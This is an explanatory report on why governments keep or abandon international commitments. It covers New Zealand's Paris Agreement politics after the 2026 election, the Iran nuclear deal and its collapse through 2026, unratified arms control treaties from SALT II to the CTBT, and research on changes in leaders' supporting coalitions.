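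New Zealand's election of 7 November 2026 made an exit from the Paris Agreement less likely. The three governing parties won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, and now need Opportunity, a new centrist party with seven seats (*Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026)). Opportunity has made staying in the agreement a condition of its support. ACT and New Zealand First have only 25 seats between them. Talks were under way on 29 November and could continue into 2027 (The Straits Times' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds ‘constructive’ coalition talks with Opportunity’s Wong*). The outgoing government can make no major decisions until the talks end. A withdrawal would take effect a year after notice.

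Even if New Zealand stays in the Paris Agreement, it may not keep its promise to halve emissions by 2030. NEWS WIRE reports that on current trends the country will miss that target by a year's worth of emissions, and that ministers have ruled out spending billions on foreign carbon credits to close the gap. New Zealand First estimates that those credits would cost up to NZ$22 billion, while the Treasury estimates up to NZ$5 billion. Canada's government used a similar estimate to justify leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Luxon could avoid the cost without leaving the Paris Agreement, because its targets are not legally binding.

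## The Iran nuclear deal after the US withdrawal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was an exchange, unlike a climate agreement, whose other members keep their own targets when one country leaves. Iran limited its nuclear programme, and other governments lifted sanctions. Donald Trump reimposed American sanctions in 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. By December 2026 the deal had collapsed, and the United States and Israel had bombed Iran in two successive years.

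### What each side gave up

Nuclear power stations and bombs both use uranium-235, but natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for each atom of it. Enrichment removes the others. At 3.67% uranium-235, enough for a power station, about 26 remain. At 20% there are four, and at 60% fewer than one. Weapons normally need about 90%, so most of the enrichment work is done long before uranium reaches that level.

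Iran concluded the deal in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. The text, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), capped enrichment at 3.67% for 15 years and limited Iran's stockpile over the same period to 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges. That amount contains about 202 kg of uranium. For ten years, Iran could run no more than 5,060 centrifuges. More than 13,000 others went into storage under international monitoring, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

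Negotiators measured these limits by "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer. Breakout time was two to three months in 2013, and the deal raised it to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. This margin was supposed to last at least ten years and then shrink as limits expired from January 2026 (*Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026).

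In return, the UN and the EU ended most of their nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016, once inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps. The United States stopped applying its own sanctions on Iranian banking, oil and shipping but did not repeal the sanctions laws. Barack Obama used powers in those laws to waive the sanctions for 120 or 180 days at a time. American compliance therefore depended on the president signing new waivers several times a year.

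### The senators' letter and the review law

In November 2015 the State Department told Congress that the deal was "not a treaty or an executive agreement, and is not a signed document". It was a political commitment. Weybrecht (2015) explains in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* that Obama already had the power to waive sanctions, so he did not need Congress to change the law. But a later president could stop waiving them.

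On 9 March 2015, before Iran agreed to the deal, 47 of the 54 Republican senators sent Iran's leaders an open letter organised by Tom Cotton. They wrote that the next president could revoke a deal without congressional approval "with the stroke of a pen", and noted that Obama would leave office in January 2017 while most of them would stay (Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter to the Leaders*).

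Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, replied that a change of administration does not release a country from its international obligations. He called the letter mostly a propaganda ploy and pointed out that five other powers and the UN Security Council would also stand behind the deal (USIP's *GOP Letter and Responses*). His argument assumed that the deal would be legally binding. The senators had assumed it would at least be an executive agreement, but its final form was even weaker. European diplomats later argued that the Security Council's endorsement, in Resolution 2231, made the deal binding. Weybrecht answers that the resolution did not require the United States to lift its domestic sanctions.

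The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 (Congressional Record), gave Congress 60 days to approve or disapprove the deal. The deal would go ahead unless both houses passed a resolution of disapproval and overrode Obama's veto. Opponents therefore needed 67 senators and about 290 representatives to block it, whereas a treaty fails unless 67 senators support it.

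They did not get that far, because on 10 September 2015 only 58 senators voted to move to a vote on disapproval, two short of the 60 required. The next day the House rejected a resolution of approval by 269 votes to 162 (Davenport (2015), in *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal*). The deal thus took effect even though a majority of each chamber opposed it. The review law had greatly enlarged Obama's win-set without persuading any of his opponents.

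*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that Obama's decision not to seek Senate approval for a treaty contributed to the eventual withdrawal. But 58 senators were willing to block the deal, so he had no prospect of finding 67 to support it, and the realistic alternative was a different deal or none. Senate approval would not have made the deal safe either, since it has not stopped Trump from leaving the 1992 climate convention. The more serious weakness was that nearly the whole Republican Party had publicly opposed the deal, so a Republican successor would please his supporters by ending it.

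### The withdrawal of May 2018

Trump kept the US in the deal for his first 15 months in office and continued to sign the sanctions waivers. In October 2017 he refused to give Congress a certification that the review law required every 90 days, arguing that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had done. His refusal let Congress reimpose sanctions by simple majorities, with no filibuster in the Senate. Republicans controlled both houses but did not do so.

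In January 2018 Trump said he would leave the deal unless Congress and the European allies fixed four faults. He wanted immediate inspections wherever inspectors asked for them, an assurance that Iran would never come close to a nuclear weapon, no expiry dates and severe sanctions on missile development. By the end of April he had replaced his secretary of state and national security adviser with Mike Pompeo and John Bolton, both critics of the deal. As a congressman, Pompeo had received the State Department's 2015 letter about the deal's legal status.

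On 8 May 2018, four days before one of the waivers expired, Trump announced that he would reimpose all the sanctions. The deal had no withdrawal clause and so no notice period. The sanctions came back in stages over 180 days, and companies trading with Iran had no other warning.

*U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (Katzman, Kerr and Heitshusen, 2018) reports that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had consistently documented Iranian compliance. Iran had twice exceeded a limit on heavy water in 2016 and had exported the excess both times. In March 2018 a senior State Department official also said that Iran was complying. Trump alleged some violations but did not use the deal's dispute procedure, which would have required him to make that case to the other members.

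The US withdrawal was a clear case of successor reversal. The US had kept Obama's promises to Iran and the other governments for more than two years when Trump withdrew because he thought the deal was bad. Katzman and colleagues warned that North Korea might become reluctant to negotiate. Kim Jong Un met Trump five weeks after the withdrawal, but research on reputation is a better test of that warning than one summit.

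### Europe's failure to preserve trade

Iran said it would keep to the deal as long as it received the economic benefits. Britain, France and Germany wanted to provide them, but the sanctions the US reimposed also applied to foreign companies. European banks and oil companies that dealt with Iran could lose access to the American market, which was worth far more to most of them.

In August 2018 the EU updated a law that forbids European companies to comply with US sanctions on Iran. Large companies left Iran anyway, including the French oil company Total, which gave up a major gas project that month. In January 2019 France, Germany and the UK set up a company called INSTEX to allow trade with Iran without sending money between Europe and Iran. A European firm selling medicine to Iran would be paid by another European firm that was buying Iranian goods, and a partner body in Iran would arrange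 for the Iranian buyer to pay the Iranian seller.

INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical goods, in 2020. Its European owners closed it in 2023 and accused Iran of obstructing it. But it could never have replaced oil sales, Iran's main source of foreign income. The European governments kept their own promise not to reimpose sanctions, but they could not make private companies trade with Iran. From Iran's side, this looked much like an involuntary defection.

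### Iran's breaches from 2019

Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits. On 8 May 2019, the anniversary of Trump's announcement, it said it would reduce its compliance in steps, and would reverse those steps if it received the promised benefits. It relied on a sentence in the deal stating that Iran would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

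| Date | Step | Highest enrichment level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | Stockpile passes 300 kg | 4.5% |
| November 2019 | Enrichment resumes at Fordow, an underground site where the deal banned it | 4.5% |
| January 2020 | Iran says it will observe no limits on its centrifuges | 4.5% |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to a level last used before the talks | 20% |
| April 2021 | Enrichment close to weapons grade | 60% |

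The first steps fit Iran's account of a measured response to sanctions, but the last two also had other causes. In November 2020 assassins killed Iran's leading nuclear scientist, and parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and less access for inspectors. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed the law but had to carry it out, although the speaker of Iran's parliament had said in 2015 that "Tehran does not have problems like those of the U.S." in this respect. The move to 60% followed sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant, for which Iran blamed Israel, and came when Joe Biden was already trying to return to the deal.

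Some of these steps were hard to reverse. Iran could export or dilute uranium, but its engineers would keep what they had learned about building and running better centrifuges. The Arms Control Association (2024) calls these gains in knowledge irreversible, and CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that they could soon make it impossible to restore a one-year breakout time, whatever limits a new agreement set.

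### The demand for a guarantee in 2021–22

Talks on reviving the deal began in Vienna in April 2021, with European diplomats carrying messages between the American and Iranian delegations. Iran asked for a guarantee that no future president would leave again. American officials replied that Biden could not legally bind his successors. In a joint statement with European leaders that October, he promised only that the United States would stay in the deal as long as Iran complied.

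No American legal form would have guaranteed Iran that the United States would not withdraw again. A later president could probably have left even a treaty, and a later Congress could have repealed a statute. Biden also did not have the votes for either. In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, told the Financial Times that Iranians could not accept a president's word as a guarantee, and suggested that Congress make a political statement of support instead. A month later, 49 of the 50 Republican senators issued a statement saying that they would not back the deal under discussion.

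The negotiators therefore looked for ways to deter a withdrawal or reduce the harm it would do. One idea was for Iran to store its newer centrifuges instead of destroying them, so that it could resume enrichment quickly if sanctions returned. This guarantee would have punished an American exit, but the same machines would also have shortened breakout time if Iran cheated, which made the deal less valuable to the United States and harder to defend in Washington.

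Another idea protected foreign companies. The last European draft, in August 2022, reportedly gave them about two and a half years free of sanctions if the United States left again. Some invented numbers show why this mattered. Suppose a company invests 100 in Iran in August 2022 and earns back 30 a year. It can count on Biden's policy only until January 2025, or 29 months, by which time it has recovered

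30 × 29 / 12 = 72.5.

If a new president then reimposes sanctions at once, the company loses more than a quarter of its money. Another 30 months of exemption would bring the total to 147.5, and the investment would make a profit even in the worst case. But a new president could cancel the exemption too, since it would rest on the same waiver powers as the rest of the deal.

The talks broke down in September 2022. Iran's demand for a guarantee was only one of the obstacles. Iran also wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, and that autumn Iran's violent response to protests and its supply of drones to Russia made a deal much less attractive to Western governments. Iran's fear of what Biden's successor might do was well founded, however, since Trump returned to office in January 2025.

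### The strikes of 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

Trump restored his earlier sanctions policy, and in April 2025 he opened talks with Iran. In May the IAEA reported that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had grown by about half in three months (Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities*). Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next planned round of talks, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The White House declared the sites "obliterated". Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA's inspectors.

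Britain, France and Germany responded by using the deal's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions, usually called snapback, which was designed to get around the Russian and Chinese vetoes. Under the deal, a member that believes another is in serious breach first goes through about a month of dispute talks. It can then notify the Security Council, which has 30 days to pass a resolution *continuing* the sanctions relief. If no resolution passes, the old sanctions return, so a single veto can end the relief and Russia and China cannot use theirs to prevent that.

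The United States had tried to use this mechanism in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's other 14 members opposed or refused to recognise the attempt, because Trump had left the deal two years earlier. The withdrawal had deprived the United States of the strongest tool the deal gave it, which the remaining governments could still use.

The Europeans gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not satisfy them. A resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four votes on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China reject their return as invalid. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* describes the deal as "effectively no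 longer in force".

### War and a short-lived agreement in 2026

Talks resumed early in 2026, but on 28 February the United States and Israel began a much larger war, whose opening airstrikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (Salem, in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them (Associated Press, in *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). The 2015 deal had also relied on waivers, which made it easy to abandon.

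This time, the June agreement broke down without an election. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed 15 days after it was made. After the midterms, which the Republicans lost partly because of the war, Qatar proposed a smaller, two-day exchange. On the first day, the United States would lift its naval blockade and release some frozen Iranian money, while Iran would let inspectors into the bombed sites. On the second, Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports (Boston 25 News' *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say*). Talks on the uranium would follow.

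Such an exchange depends very little on what either government will do next year, but it cannot settle the dispute over the uranium, which had stalled the talks by 21 November. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never resume enrichment, while Araghchi wanted assurances against another war (Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*). In 2021 Iran had mainly feared what Biden's successor would do, but it now has to decide whether to trust a president who has already left one agreement and attacked Iran twice.

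### Whether the deal's flaws justified leaving

Supporters of the withdrawal argue that Obama gave Iran permanent benefits in exchange for a temporary delay in its nuclear program. Trump said that Iran could reach the verge of a weapon in a short time "even if Iran fully complies" (USIP's *Exiting the Deal Part 1*). This was a fair description of the deal's later years. Obama himself had said in April 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, once Iran was running advanced centrifuges. By then Iran would also have had years of oil income, and its trading partners would have been reluctant to stop doing business there.

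The deal also left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region. The White House said that money from sanctions relief helped pay for both (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ending United States Participation Unacceptable Iran Deal*). A president who thought the deal dangerous had some reason to leave before foreign companies had invested heavily.

Defenders of the deal reply that most of these dangers lay far in the future. When Trump withdrew from the deal, the main limits on centrifuges were due to last almost eight more years and the cap on enrichment almost thirteen. Within three years of the withdrawal, Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen to about 12 days, from about a year under the deal. Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons also had no expiry date, and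 leaving the deal did nothing to restrain its missiles or its allies.

The expiry dates were therefore a better reason to negotiate an extension than to leave in 2018. European governments had been working on a supplementary agreement about the expiry dates and missiles. After the withdrawal, a State Department official said of those talks, "We got close." Iran had refused to renegotiate, so an agreement among the allies might not have changed its plans, but the allies would have had years to apply pressure together while the limits held.

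Trump's supporters can answer that Iran took its most serious steps under Biden, and that force has since damaged its nuclear programme more than any agreement. American intelligence estimates that the 2025 attacks lengthened the time Iran would need to build a weapon, to as much as a year. The first two months of the 2026 war did not change that estimate (Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026)). But an American official gave Congress roughly the same figure in 2013, before the deal, when inspectors could visit Iran's declared sites and Iran had no uranium enriched to 60%. Iran now has 440.9 kg of such uranium by the IAEA's count, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further, and much of it is hidden.

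## Arms control treaties signed but not ratified, from SALT II to the CTBT

Barack Obama never sought formal ratification of the Iran deal, and his successor left it within three years. Earlier presidents did want the Senate's approval for four nuclear treaties:

- the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, with the Soviet Union
- SALT II, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, with the Soviet Union in 1979
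- START II, the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, with Russia in 1993
- the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which most of the world has signed

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to enter into force, and SALT II, START II and the CTBT never did. Governments still kept to most of the limits in each treaty except START II.

### What a signature requires

Signing a treaty usually commits a government only to consider ratifying it. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) also requires a signatory to avoid acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, unless entry into force is "unduly delayed". The United States has signed the Vienna Convention without ratifying it, but American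 officials accept many of its rules as customary law.

A signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before ratification requires much less than full compliance. If a treaty caps each side at 100 missiles, a signatory with 95 that builds ten more before ratification has hardly defeated its purpose, because it can still scrap five if the treaty takes effect. A nuclear test by a signatory of a test ban is more likely to breach the duty, because the explosion cannot be undone.

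A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can end that duty by stating that it will not join. This requires no vote or notice period. In May 2002, George W. Bush's administration wrote to the UN that the United States would not join the International Criminal Court, whose treaty Bill Clinton had signed 16 months earlier. The United States has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, so a president could end the duty under that treaty in the same way.

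### SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers to a combined total of 2,400 at first and 2,250 from 1981. Within that total, each side could have up to 1,200 launchers for missiles that carried several warheads, or 1,320 if bombers armed with cruise missiles were included. The treaty was to run until the end of 1985.

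Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, to delay the debate on SALT II, although he still thought ratification was in the national interest (American Presidency Project, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary*, 1980). Ronald Reagan later claimed that the treaty had been heading for defeat anyway, in which case the delay spared Carter a formal rejection. Carter meant to bring the treaty back, but he lost the 1980 election to Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II.

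Carter and Brezhnev each said in 1980 that they would observe SALT II as long as the other side did. Reagan adopted a similar policy in 1982, promising not to "undercut" the agreement if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. According to the secret 1985 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)*, this promised less than full compliance, because "no undercut" could allow steps that broke the treaty's terms but were reversible.

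McFarlane called the policy "fairly painless to date" because the United States had scrapped only ageing weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected it to have little effect on new weapons for another two or three years (*Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Kelley)*). In May 1986, for example, a new Trident submarine with 24 launchers was about to start sea trials, so the navy had to dismantle two older Poseidon submarines with 16 launchers each to stay under the limit of 1,200. It had long planned to retire both because their reactor cores were nearly exhausted.

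The Soviet Union scrapped more than 500 missiles and bombers, compared with 48 for the United States, according to an aide to a senator who wanted to keep the limits (Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*). In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1987), Reagan nevertheless accused Moscow of breaking its promise in four ways. He said it had deployed a forbidden new type of missile (the SS-25), encrypted data from missile tests, concealed which launchers belonged to which missiles, and exceeded the limit on total launchers and bombers.

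The Los Angeles Times reported in November 1986 that the Reagan administration had not accused the Soviets of having too many weapons. But *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, a secret paper sent to Reagan that spring, stated that they exceeded the overall limit but were still dismantling multi-warhead systems to make room for new ones. This was the view of Reagan's own staff, but they had little reason to invent Soviet restraint in a private memo.

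Observing an unratified treaty also did not produce the cuts it required. SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to remove about 270 launchers and bombers by 1981, while American forces were already below the limit (Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*). The New Republic's *Why to Comply* (1985) pointed out that Reagan could have obtained a one-sided Soviet reduction by ratifying the treaty.

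### Why Reagan kept the SALT II limits, then dropped them

Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to exceed the limits. Secretary of State George Shultz strongly opposed it, while Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to do so at once. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought the military effect was too marginal to decide the question. Poindexter's main concern was political, and he warned that dropping the limits without a strong military reason would make it much harder to get help from Congress and the allies.

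In Putnam's terms, the two-thirds rule had made the win-set for ratifying SALT II very small. But Reagan also needed Congress to fund new missiles, which required ordinary majorities, and Congress had already urged him not to undercut the agreement before the end of 1985. Congress as a whole could therefore make the treaty hard to abandon even though the Senate was too hostile to approve it.

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits (Reagan Library (1986)). It stayed within them until 28 November, when the air force deployed its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles and took the American total past the limit of 1,320. The other NATO members had all urged Reagan to reconsider. The Soviet Union said it no longer considered itself bound either, but a Soviet spokesman saw "no reason for us to hurry up with any action" (Los Angeles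 Times' *SALT Violation Will Hurt Talks, Kremlin Asserts*).

Even if the Senate had approved the treaty, it would have expired 11 months before then. Reagan replaced the SALT limits with a promise not to deploy more launchers and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. A government study that October favored such unilateral statements over a new agreement because they were easier to change and opponents would find it harder to argue that the statements needed Congress's consent (*Memorandum From Sven Kraemer and Robert Linhard*).

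### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapons tests with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. That year, each government said it would observe the limit while it waited for ratification (FAS's *TTBT*).

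The Senate's doubts were about cheating. American analysts estimated the size of a Soviet test from its seismic waves, but the same explosion produces a stronger signal in some rock than in other rock. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a tenfold increase in yield raises the seismic magnitude by 0.8, and that the rock at the Soviet site adds 0.3 compared with the American site in Nevada. Analysts who ignored the difference would overestimate the yield by a factor of

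10^(0.3 / 0.8) ≈ 2.4.

A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 360.

Reagan's administration concluded that the Soviet Union had "likely" broken the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, disagreed in 1988. It found that the estimated yields of Soviet tests were within the range expected if no test had exceeded the limit.

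Negotiations on better checks began in November 1987. The next year, in the Joint Verification Experiments, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these experiments with opening the way to ratification. In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol, which let each side measure the other's larger tests on site. In one method, the spreading shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb, and the wave's speed showed how powerful the explosion was.

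That September the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. The treaty had gone 16 years without a vote, and its 150-kiloton limit had not changed. Better verification brought the limit within the Senate's win-set, although the end of the Cold War must have helped too. The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

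### START II

George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993, 17 days before Bush left office. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The Senate approved it in January 1996 (Congressional Research Service (2003)).

The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, took another four years to approve START II. Some members objected to NATO's expansion or feared that the United States would abandon the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences (Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma*). In 1997 the two governments agreed to give Russia more time to make the cuts and signed side agreements on the ABM Treaty. The Duma then postponed votes on START II after American airstrikes on Iraq in December 1998 and on Yugoslavia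 in March 1999.

The Russian Duma approved START II on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131 (Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II*). But the Russian law let the treaty enter into force only after the United States had also approved the 1997 agreements. Many Republican senators wanted more missile defences and disliked those agreements, and the Senate never voted on them. Both legislatures had approved START II, but on different terms, so no single deal was inside both win-sets.

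In December 2001 George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. The declaration ended Russia's duty as a signatory, but Boese (2002) considered it more symbolic than substantive in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*. Three weeks before the declaration, Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed a treaty that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads.

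The new treaty set lower limits than START II but did not ban land-based missiles with several warheads. Russia kept such missiles and later built new ones, while the United States gradually removed the extra warheads from its own. The ban would have constrained Russia more than the United States because Russia relied more heavily on land-based missiles.

### The CTBT in the Senate

The CTBT bans all nuclear test explosions. Clinton was the first leader to sign it, on 24 September 1996, but Republicans controlled the Senate and held no vote for three years. In autumn 1999 the majority leader, Trent Lott, suddenly scheduled one. Clinton knew he would lose and asked Lott, who opposed the treaty, for a postponement. Carter had made a similar request in 1980, but to a majority leader of his own party. Sixty-two senators also signed a letter asking for a delay, but a few Republicans would not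 agree to one.

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the CTBT by 51 votes to 48, leaving supporters 19 short of the 67 they needed. Senator Robert Byrd, a former majority leader, voted "present" to protest the hurried debate. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads.

The Senate's defeat of the CTBT was an involuntary defection in Putnam's sense, since Clinton wanted to ratify the treaty. It did not clearly end the duty under Article 18, because Clinton said the United States would continue to refrain from tests. Later presidents kept the signature. Trump's first administration announced in 2018 that it would not seek ratification, which arguably made clear that the United States did not intend to join. But Joe Biden then supported the treaty again, so the legal position is uncertain.

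### Why 44 states can each block the treaty

American ratification would not have been enough to bring the CTBT into force. It takes effect only 180 days after ratification by all of 44 named states, which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. Each of the 44 can therefore block the treaty for everyone. Even if each state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would do so is only

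0.95^44 ≈ 0.10.

In September 2026, nine of the 44 ratifications the CTBT needs to enter into force were missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia had ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

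Putin signed both Russia's ratification of the CTBT and its revocation, so the reversal did not come from a new leader. He said he wanted to put Russia in the same position as the United States, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Russia remains a signatory and still hosts monitoring stations for the treaty.

### The testing pause and the American statements since 2025

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBT's organisation, counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the treaty, carried out all the announced tests in those three decades. This does not prove that signing stopped anyone from testing, because the five largest nuclear powers had all stopped before the treaty opened for signature, the United States in 1992.

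The CTBT's organisation runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors even though the treaty is not in force. It cannot yet demand on-site inspections, which would matter most for very small explosions.

At the end of October 2025, Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) explain in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order was hard to interpret, because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and already does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some listeners thought Trump meant missiles. He accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny.

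Russia's foreign ministry responded in September 2026 by repeating Putin's position that Russia would keep to the CTBT but take countermeasures if the United States or another signatory tested (Shorouk News). By the start of October, the published American activity was still non-nuclear. The government had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to imitate a "decoupled" nuclear test, in which a large underground cavity muffles the blast. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the aim was to get better at detecting the kind of secret test that China allegedly conducts.

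The United States would probably gain little from a real nuclear test. It has carried out more than 1,000, compared with China's 45, and can use the data from them in computer simulations. According to experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025), other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up.

### Why some unratified limits held

| Limit | Cost of keeping it | How others could check | Result |
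| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT II ceilings | Low for the United States until late 1986 | Satellites could count most of the weapons | Largely kept, 1980–86 |
| 150-kiloton limit on tests | Fairly low, as both sides wanted smaller warheads | Seismic sensors, with disputed results | Apparently kept, 1976–90 |
| START II ban on multi-warhead land-based missiles | High for Russia | Inspections under the earlier START I treaty | Russia kept the missiles |
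| CTBT ban on test explosions | Low for countries with much test data | A global sensor network, weak on very small tests | No announced test by a signatory |

The cost of complying explains the difference better than verification does. Inspectors could have counted the warheads on Russian missiles, yet the START II ban failed. The 150-kiloton limit held even though the two governments could not agree on how to measure a test's yield. Rough measurements may have been enough, since a test several times over the limit would have stood out.

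This also makes the record less impressive than it looks. Governments tend to sign limits that suit their plans, and some of these limits were generous. Reagan complained that SALT II let each side increase its multi-warhead land-based launchers to 820, when the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 600 at the time of signing. The number of warheads on Soviet ballistic missiles rose from about 7,000 to over 9,000 while both sides were observing the treaty. Still, the limits made both governments dismantle some weapons, and Weinberger's wish to keep the two Poseidon submarines shows that the ceilings constrained the United States.

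Mutual restraint also depends on what each side believes the other is doing. Reagan justified leaving the SALT limits by pointing to Soviet violations, some of them disputed. Trump and Putin have both made their countries' decisions on nuclear testing depend on what other countries do. Sensors can miss a very small or muffled explosion, and without inspections an accused government has no agreed way to clear itself. Even a false suspicion could therefore end the pause in testing.

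## What the data show about changes in leaders' supporting coalitions

Famous reversals, such as Trump's exits from the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal, are a poor guide to how often new governments break their predecessors' promises, because newspapers rarely report on agreements that a new government keeps. To estimate that rate, researchers need records from many countries that include the promises new governments kept.

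The political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds and Michaela Mattes have compiled records of changes in leaders' supporting coalitions. They find that foreign policy tends to change when a leader comes to power with a different supporting coalition, but that in most areas it changes less in democracies than in other countries. This is hard to reconcile with the American record on climate, partly because of which policies they measured.

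### How researchers code a change of coalition

A country can change leaders without changing the leader's supporting coalition. In June 1993 Kim Campbell succeeded Brian Mulroney as prime minister of Canada, but they belonged to the same party and relied on broadly the same supporters. Ireland's supporting coalition did change in March 1973, when a government led by Fine Gael replaced a government of its rival, Fianna Fáil.

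Leeds and Mattes recorded this difference in the Change in Source of Leader Support (CHISOLS) dataset, which Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (2016) introduced in *Measuring change in source of leader support*. The version released that year covered 2,412 leaders of 169 countries from 1919 to 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016). The data now run to 2018.

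For each country, the researchers identified the leader, the date of each transition, and the groups whose support the leader needed to keep and use power. They recorded a change of coalition if those groups differed from the previous leader's. A University of Gothenburg database that republishes the figures counts a new coalition only if it held power for more than 30 consecutive days (QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year*).

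The coding depends on who supports a leader, not on what the leader then does. If the researchers had treated a new policy as a sign of a new coalition, their finding that new coalitions change policy would be circular.

### Military alliances

Alliances are a convenient test because they are written promises, often with an end date, which makes early exits easy to identify. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. Changes in a leader's supporting coalition were associated with decisions to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end in nondemocratic countries, but had no effect on the probability of an early end in democracies.

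This result went against a common worry that democracies are unreliable partners because they replace their leaders so often. But not finding an effect doesn't show that there is none, especially if few democracies ended alliances early.

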